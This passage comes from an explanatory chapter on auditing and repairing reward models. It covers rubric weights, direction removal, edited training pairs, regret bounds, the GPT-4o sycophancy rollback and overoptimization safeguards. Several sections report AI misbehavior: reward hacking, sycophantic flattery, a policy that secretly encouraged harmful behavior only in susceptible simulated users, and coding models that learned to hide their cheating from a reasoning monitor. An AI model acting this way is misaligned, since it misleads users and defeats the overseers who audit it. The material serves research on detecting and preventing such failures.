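where each s is a score and each w is its weight. To set the weights, the team asked three open models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, to rank answers with the constitution as their guide. They then fitted a separate set of weights to each model's rankings.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the weight on sycophancy in Gemma's reward was positive, meaning that Gemma tended to rank the more sycophantic answer higher when all other scores were equal. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Giving a judge better instructions is evidently not a reliable repair by itself. The rubric showed Gemma's preference as a single weight that the team could change, whereas an ordinary reward model trained on Gemma's rankings could have learned the same preference without any single weight to reveal it.

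A judge can't reliably recognize sycophancy in a single answer, because the assistant might sincerely agree with the user. The team therefore had the judge compare each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. To test the repair, they asked the trained models to rate poems and mathematical solutions after the user had claimed to like or dislike them. Penalizing sycophancy more heavily shrank the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also shrank for written arguments, which had not appeared in training. Some difference remained, partly because the judge's scores were imprecise.

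The team also fitted a version in which the rankings still determined how much each criterion mattered, but no undesirable behavior could have a positive weight and no desirable one a negative weight. The results were similar. Such constraints require someone to decide in advance which behaviors are desirable, and the team left the criteria for liberal and conservative arguments unconstrained.

Other weights trade one goal against another. When the team raised the weight on fulfilling requests, all three models gave more helpful but also more harmful answers to risky prompts. No audit can determine the right balance, but a rubric shows which balance the developers have chosen.

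A second experiment tested whether a rubric can block a bias that it doesn't name. The models recommended one of two occupations for a person, one mostly held by women and one by men. The team flipped a growing share of the preference labels toward gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations as the share rose, and the bias spread to movie recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric changed little, even without constraints on the weights. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently by gender, but no criterion recorded which gender benefited, so the fitted weights couldn't directly express the stereotype.

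A rubric is the same kind of filter as the X-ray in the knee study, where the network could learn only the part of reported pain that was visible in the image. A developer can use a rubric to keep a misleading feature out of the reward, much as an analyst can drop the neighborhood from a model that predicts arrests.

The judge is the filter's weak point because it reads the full text. If it rates answers in one dialect as less clear or less accurate, those answers will lose points under several criteria that seem unrelated to dialect, and no weight will be labeled as a dialect penalty. An auditor should therefore run matched pairs through the judge as well as inspect the weights. A rubric also gives developers no direct control over behavior that nobody thought to include.

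### Removing a feature from the scores

Developers can sometimes correct a reward model without retraining it. The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty for each word in an answer. Fein and colleagues warn that developers usually tune such penalties on answers to many different questions at once, so the penalties may fail when the task is to choose among answers to the same question.

Their own method works inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, the model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists for padded correct answers and for concise ones, and subtract one average from the other. After scaling the result to length 1, they have a direction, p, that corresponds to padding. They then remove that direction from every answer:

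h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far an answer lies along the direction. In an invented example, a padded answer lies at 6 and its concise version at 2, and each unit adds half a point to the score, so padding adds 2 points. After the subtraction, both answers lie at 0 and padding adds nothing.

The method reduced length bias in both the oldest model, which favored padding, and the newer models, which penalized it, without making any of them worse at recognizing concise correct answers. It also reduced the penalty for hedging. The reward models still preferred a direct statement when they could identify the correct answer, but now preferred a hedged one when they couldn't. The method also reduced biases related to the order of options, and accuracy on a general benchmark did not fall significantly.

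The method worked poorly on sycophancy and on the preference for particular models' writing styles. Sycophancy depends on how an answer relates to the user's opinion, so there may be no single direction to remove. Fein and colleagues suggest that such features are entangled with real quality and with one another, so removing one direction may only redirect the bias. The method is a reasonable first repair for simple features, but an auditor should retest the other known biases afterwards.

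The nearest equivalent for a decision model is to convert scores separately for each group, so that the same final score means the same average health. A hospital could do this without access to the vendor's code, but it would have to use each patient's race in the decision. Correcting the label avoids using race at that stage, because analysts need it only when they prepare the training records.

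### Retraining on edited answers

He and colleagues used their explainer to find six features that seemed to raise one reward model's scores without improving the answers. The features included padding, polished wording, restating the user's question and adding precise uncertainty ranges. In one example, the plain answer gives an expected accuracy of about 70 percent, and the edited version adds that confidence in this estimate should be 80 to 90 percent.

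To build the new training data, the researchers took existing pairs of answers, kept the preferred answer unchanged, and had an AI model insert one of the features into the rejected answer. They then discarded any pair in which the preferred answer was no longer clearly better. Further training on these pairs teaches the reward model not to change its ranking because of the feature.

They compared this with training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows overall and sycophancy scores on a reward-hacking benchmark, where higher is better.

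| Reward model | Overall: original | Overall: ordinary data | Overall: edited data | Sycophancy: original | Sycophancy: ordinary data | Sycophancy: edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 | 66.2 | 72.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 72.4 | 78.6 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |

More ordinary data raised every model's overall score but lowered its score for sycophancy. One would expect this if the ordinary data contained a preference for agreement, since more examples would reinforce it. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that more data was fixing the problem.

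The edited data did better, raising the sycophancy score above its starting point in two of the three models, but they lowered it in Skywork. For Skywork, their overall advantage over ordinary data was only 0.4 points. On a separate test of general judgment, FsfairX improved by 1.7 points, while RM-Mistral-7B lost 1.3 and Skywork lost 0.4.

Because the researchers always inserted the feature into the worse answer, a reward model could learn to penalize the feature itself. That would be harmful if the feature were an uncertainty range, which careful answers to scientific questions often need. The bias against long answers in newer reward models is an overcorrection of this kind. Developers could reduce the risk by adding pairs in which the better answer has the feature and by testing for bias in both directions.

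### Where to put the cost of errors

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that training a model to weight errors by how much they matter can backfire. Their main example is a model that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia at a hospital that considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

The hospital could multiply the loss on every pneumonia case by 99 during training. Alternatively, it could train the model with an ordinary loss to estimate the probability of pneumonia, q, and apply the weight of 99 afterwards. It would then flag a patient whenever 99q > 1 − q, which means whenever q exceeds 1 percent.

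Autor and colleagues compared the two approaches by the hospital's own standard, the weighted loss. Adjusting afterwards gave an average loss of 0.749, compared with 0.805 for training with the weights, and did better in every run and at every stage of training. It also had a lower average loss for the other chest conditions they tried and on two sets of everyday images.

Their explanation is that a model has to learn to tell cases apart and also choose what to output. The weights give it the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. Under weighted training, the best output for a patient whose true probability is q is

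99q / (99q + 1 − q)

The weighted model outputs 0.92 for a patient with a 10 percent chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for a patient with a 50 percent chance. These outputs are so close that learning to distinguish the two patients reduces the loss only slightly. Suppose a feature divides patients with a 50 percent chance into two equal groups, with chances of 20 and 80 percent. For these patients, learning the feature would reduce the ordinary loss by 28 percent but the weighted loss by only 15 percent. Because training works by reducing the loss, it pushes the weighted model less strongly toward learning the feature.

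The effect on decisions was smaller than the effect on the loss. A measure of how well the final classifications served the hospital improved by 5.8 percent for pneumonia, but on average it did not change for two of the other three chest conditions. The hospital's costs still have to be included at some stage, since training with the weights did better than ordinary training with no adjustment.

This finding concerns the loss function, which determines how heavily training penalizes each mistake. Both approaches learned from the same labels, so the result doesn't count against relabeling. Adjusting predictions afterwards won't repair a biased label. Suppose patients in one group have a 1.5 percent chance of pneumonia, but doctors record only half of their cases. A model that accurately predicts the records will estimate their risk at 0.75 percent, so a hospital with a 1 percent cutoff will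 fail to flag them.

A developer whose reward model screens for dangerous answers faces the same two problems. The experiments covered image classifiers, not models trained on comparisons, but they give the developer a reason to try estimating the probability of danger with an ordinary loss and then setting a low cutoff. The low cutoff will catch more of the borderline answers. But if the raters didn't recognize a type of danger, the model will rate answers with that danger as almost certainly safe, and the developer will need new labels from people who can recognize it.

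## Testing the repaired reward model under optimization

Researchers could test repairs to the health-cost algorithm on past records because next year's patients would resemble last year's, whichever label the model had learned from. But the answers a reward model scores change once a policy trains on those scores. The policy writes more of whatever scores well, and after enough training its answers may look little like the ones auditors checked. A developer who has repaired a reward model therefore also has to train a policy with it and audit that policy's answers.

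### Why a low average error isn't enough

Suppose experts rate answers for quality from 0 to 10, and a reward model's scores match their ratings exactly except for one type of answer, which falsely tells the user that a task is done. Experts rate this answer 0, but the reward model scores it 10. If it makes up one in 1,000 of the audited answers, the average error is only 0.01 points, and the reward model passes the audit. The best of the other answers are rated 8. A policy trained hard enough will still give the false answer every time, because no other answer scores as high. Users then get an answer rated 0 when they could have had one rated 8, a shortfall that researchers call regret.

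A low average error does limit regret if every type of answer is common enough in the audited data. For a policy that earns the highest possible score,

regret ≤ ε / p

where ε is the average error and p is the share of the rarest type. To make the policy choose a bad type over the best one, the errors on those two types must add up to at least the difference in quality between them, and they raise the average error by at least p times their sum. In the example, ε / p is 10 points, which is no protection on a ten-point scale. An average error below 0.001 would keep regret under 1 point. But whatever error a developer achieves, some type of answer may be rare enough to defeat the guarantee, and many things a language model could write never appear in the audited data at all.

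Experiments have also found that higher reward model accuracy does not reliably produce better policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained with it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained a language model to act as a judge and saved several versions during training. A version with 79.2 percent accuracy on existing comparisons produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent. However, another learned reward model graded the policies, and its scoring may also shift on unfamiliar answers.

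*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on benchmark answers can be misleading when the policy's answers are substantially different. That would explain such results, although neither experiment isolates the cause.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

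OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and consistency with the Model Spec, its written principles for model behavior. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, even though each change had looked beneficial by itself.

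Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test that tracked sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the favorable results and released the model.

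The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider a trial phase with volunteers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better label, though people who enjoy flattery may stay satisfied with it for a long time. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, was warier. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes his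 comment that any use of thumbs-up data is risky because people don't yet understand all the ways it can go wrong.

A label audit would probably have caught the problem. OpenAI had already stated its target, since the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. The Oracle Test would then have shown the weakness of the new signal, because even a perfect predictor of thumbs-up ratings rewards agreement whenever users like being agreed with. Auditors would also have known to check for sycophancy, because OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

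The user test was a poor check because it relied on thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise. The expert testers were the closest thing to an independent measure. OpenAI could have quantified their unease by giving the model pairs of prompts that differed only in the user's stated opinion and measuring how much its assessment changed. The test would have needed to use the finished policy, since the changes seem to have caused the problem in combination.

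### Why users' ratings mislead

*Science* published the full version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in March 2026, with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Compared with people whose model disapproved of their actions, those with a sycophantic model felt about 25 percent more strongly that they were in the right. They were also about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

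The effects were larger, up to 62 and 28 percent, when participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. Yet across the three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the added experiment, participants who believed the reply came from an AI rated its source lower than those who believed it came from a person did, but the advice affected their judgment just as much.

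It is harder to show that the flattery left people worse off. In the imagined disputes, members of an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, so an apology was probably due, but nobody had judged who was wrong in the real conflicts. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may have come from the disapproving replies making people more apologetic. Still, a developer who trained on these ratings would push the policy toward replies that make people less willing to apologize, without having decided that this was good for them.

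Training on ratings can also cause harm that doesn't show up in averages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2 percent of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behavior, and their conversations contained hints of their character. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

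This model did not differ from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data.

Filtering out conversations that another AI model judged harmful often helped, but it could also backfire. In a simulated booking service, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The assistant instead learned to steer users away from booking.

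All the users were simulated, and the team designed the susceptible ones to be easily persuaded, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen with real feedback. A policy that treats 98 percent of users well will pass about 98 percent of random checks, so an auditor could miss how it treats the rest. The test by group would reveal the difference, but only if somebody thought to define the group. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting suspicious answers to the prompts used in training, because other prompts may lack the cues that set off the behavior.

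This risk is lower with paid raters. A policy usually has no information about who will rate an answer, so training can only exploit weaknesses common among the raters. These include the label biases that an audit of preference data looks for.

### Auditing the policy during training

1. Before training, choose an independent measure and a fixed set of prompts, and record the starting policy's results.
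2. Save the policy at several stages of training and have each saved version answer the same prompts.
3. At each stage, compare the average reward with the independent measure, both overall and by group. Repeat the matched-pair tests using the policy's new answers.
4. If the reward keeps rising while the independent measure levels off or falls, stop and return to the last version for which both were improving.
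5. Collect new labels for answers on which the reward and the independent measure disagree, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early test of this kind. The researchers trained several policies against the same reward model at increasing levels of optimization pressure, then asked people to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. As the pressure increased, people liked the summaries more, then less. Under the strongest pressure, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

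A reward can also remain reliable under optimization. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge's scores using answers from four other models, then kept the resulting reward fixed while training a small policy. It compared all 25,600 answers in each run with an answer key that the judge had not seen. The average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers, and answers got longer without earning more reward. The check was easy because every question had a known answer.

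Experts cost far more, and small samples produce noisy results. Suppose experts check 200 answers at each stage and the share of correct answers falls from 80 to 75 percent. The drop is about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 800 answers it is about 2.4 times its standard error, but checking 800 answers at ten minutes each takes more than 130 hours. Using the same prompts at every stage usually reduces the noise, and a developer could use a cheaper measure between the expert checks.

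*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking answers that earn unusually high rewards but have weak independent support. These answers are good candidates for new labels, but they are unrepresentative, so the developer should also label some randomly chosen answers to avoid another overcorrection like the one for length.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of training a policy and retraining its reward model, using a gold-standard reward model in place of people. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

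*EvoRS* (2026) repairs the reward during a single training run, using failures found in the policy's own answers. The original model scored 64.5 on a role-playing test. It scored 62.0 after training with an existing rubric-based method and 66.4 after training with *EvoRS* instead. The researchers hid their audit categories from the component that redesigned the reward, so it could not tailor the reward to the audit.

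That separation matters because a model can learn to exploit any signal that guides its training. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor read the reasoning of coding models for signs of cheating. When researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training, the models learned to hide their intent and kept cheating. Wang and colleagues also warn that, without outside evidence, a policy and a reward model that keep adapting to each other can settle on shared errors.

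Using a measure to decide when to stop optimizing also makes it less independent as a test. If a developer picks the version that scores best out of ten saved ones, its score is probably a little too high because of luck. A final check should use new prompts and, if possible, a different measure.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most familiar safeguard is a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, which the InstructGPT team used. Developers usually measure the distance by KL divergence, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad. A harmful change can also be small on average. In the example of the false answer, a policy that goes from giving it once in 1,000 answers to giving it every time has a KL divergence of ln(1,000), or about 6.9. If the policy does this with only 2 percent of users, the average over all users is about 0.14.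 A limit on average distance strict enough to prevent this harm would also prevent much useful training, since choosing the best of 16 answers produces a KL divergence of 1.84.

Early stopping limits optimization in a different way. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule for a developer who knows roughly how wrong the proxy could be. They represent the proxy and the true reward as directions in a space of possible behavior and measure the error as the angle θ between them. Early training can move almost straight in the proxy's direction. Later, the limits of what is possible force it to turn aside, and each step gains less. The rule is to stop when

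gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible gain

Suppose the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is at most 30 degrees, so sin θ is at most 0.5. While training raises the proxy reward at no less than half the steepest possible rate, it is moving within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction. That puts it within 90 degrees of any true reward the developer considers possible, so the true reward cannot fall. Once the rate drops below half, further training would lower at least one of those possible rewards.

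The team tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments without the rule and in none with it, but the rule's policies lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Because the rule protects against every true reward within the angle, it often stops training while it is still helping. It also loses its guarantee if the developer underestimates the angle. For a language model, measuring the distance moved would take a lot of computation and be imprecise. Stopping when an independent measure falls is more practical, though some damage has occurred by then.

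Another safeguard is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. This reduces errors that differ between models, but models trained on the same raters' choices will share the raters' biases, such as a bias against a dialect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes that combining models makes rewards more robust but leaves blind spots that a policy can exploit. Scoring every answer several times also adds computation to training.

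Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy across the starting policy's behavior, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this description. After rescaling the rewards, the policy maximizes

r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

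where m is the average proxy reward and χ² measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The second term works as a penalty for moving away, and it grows as the proxy becomes less trustworthy. With r at 0.9, its weight is about half that of the proxy reward. With r at 0.4, it is about 2.3 times as large.

They tested this on five simulated tasks, including traffic control and a small version of RLHF in which a larger language model supplied the true reward. Their policies had better worst-case results than those trained with an earlier penalty method and remained competitive on the true reward. In the RLHF task, using an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the starting policy.

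Liu and colleagues acknowledge that preparing for the worst case can make a policy too cautious. They reduce the problem by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out implausible worst cases. This version lost its advantage when the true reward included other features. The guarantee also covers only behavior that the starting policy sometimes shows.

Whoever applies the penalty also has to choose r without seeing the true reward. The team tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. An auditor could instead estimate r by having experts rate a sample of the starting policy's answers and correlating their ratings with the reward model's scores. But if the experts share the raters' biases, the estimate will be too high and the penalty too weak.

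### How decision models change their own data

Decision models can also change the records that later versions learn from. A care program may prevent the hospital stays that would have marked a patient as needing help. Police patrols can keep an error going indefinitely. Suppose two neighborhoods have equal crime, but police have patrolled one more heavily and made 60 percent of their arrests there. If the department assigns patrols in proportion to predicted arrests, and arrests are proportional to patrols, that neighborhood will have 60 percent of arrests again each year, and the prediction will keep looking accurate.

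The error grows if the department concentrates patrols further. If it assigns them in proportion to the square of each neighborhood's predicted arrests, the first neighborhood's share rises to 69 percent after one year and 84 percent after two. This process doesn't search for high scores, since the model never compares patrol plans to see which produces the most arrests, and its predictions can't change until new records arrive. By contrast, a policy in training gets a score for each answer almost immediately. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behavior emerge within a few rounds of training.

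People can search for ways to raise a decision model's scores, which the model does not do itself. For example, clinics could order unneeded tests to get their patients into a program. People need to know what raises the score and have a reason to raise it, and they usually get far fewer attempts than a policy trained against a reward model.

Liu and colleagues cite the health-cost study as a real-world example of reward hacking, but it doesn't clearly meet the definition they use, which requires that optimizing the proxy lead to a worse true result than the starting policy. The study compared the cost label with other labels but didn't compare the algorithm with how hospitals chose patients before they used one.

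The slower pace of decision models gives auditors time to repeat their tests after each year of use, but they would still need to watch for feedback from the repaired label. If a hospital ranks patients by recorded chronic conditions, those who enter the program will have more appointments, and doctors may find and record more of their illnesses. Their scores could then rise the next year even if their health had not changed, while patients outside the program remained undiagnosed. Auditors could check for this by giving the same laboratory tests to a random sample of patients inside and outside the program.
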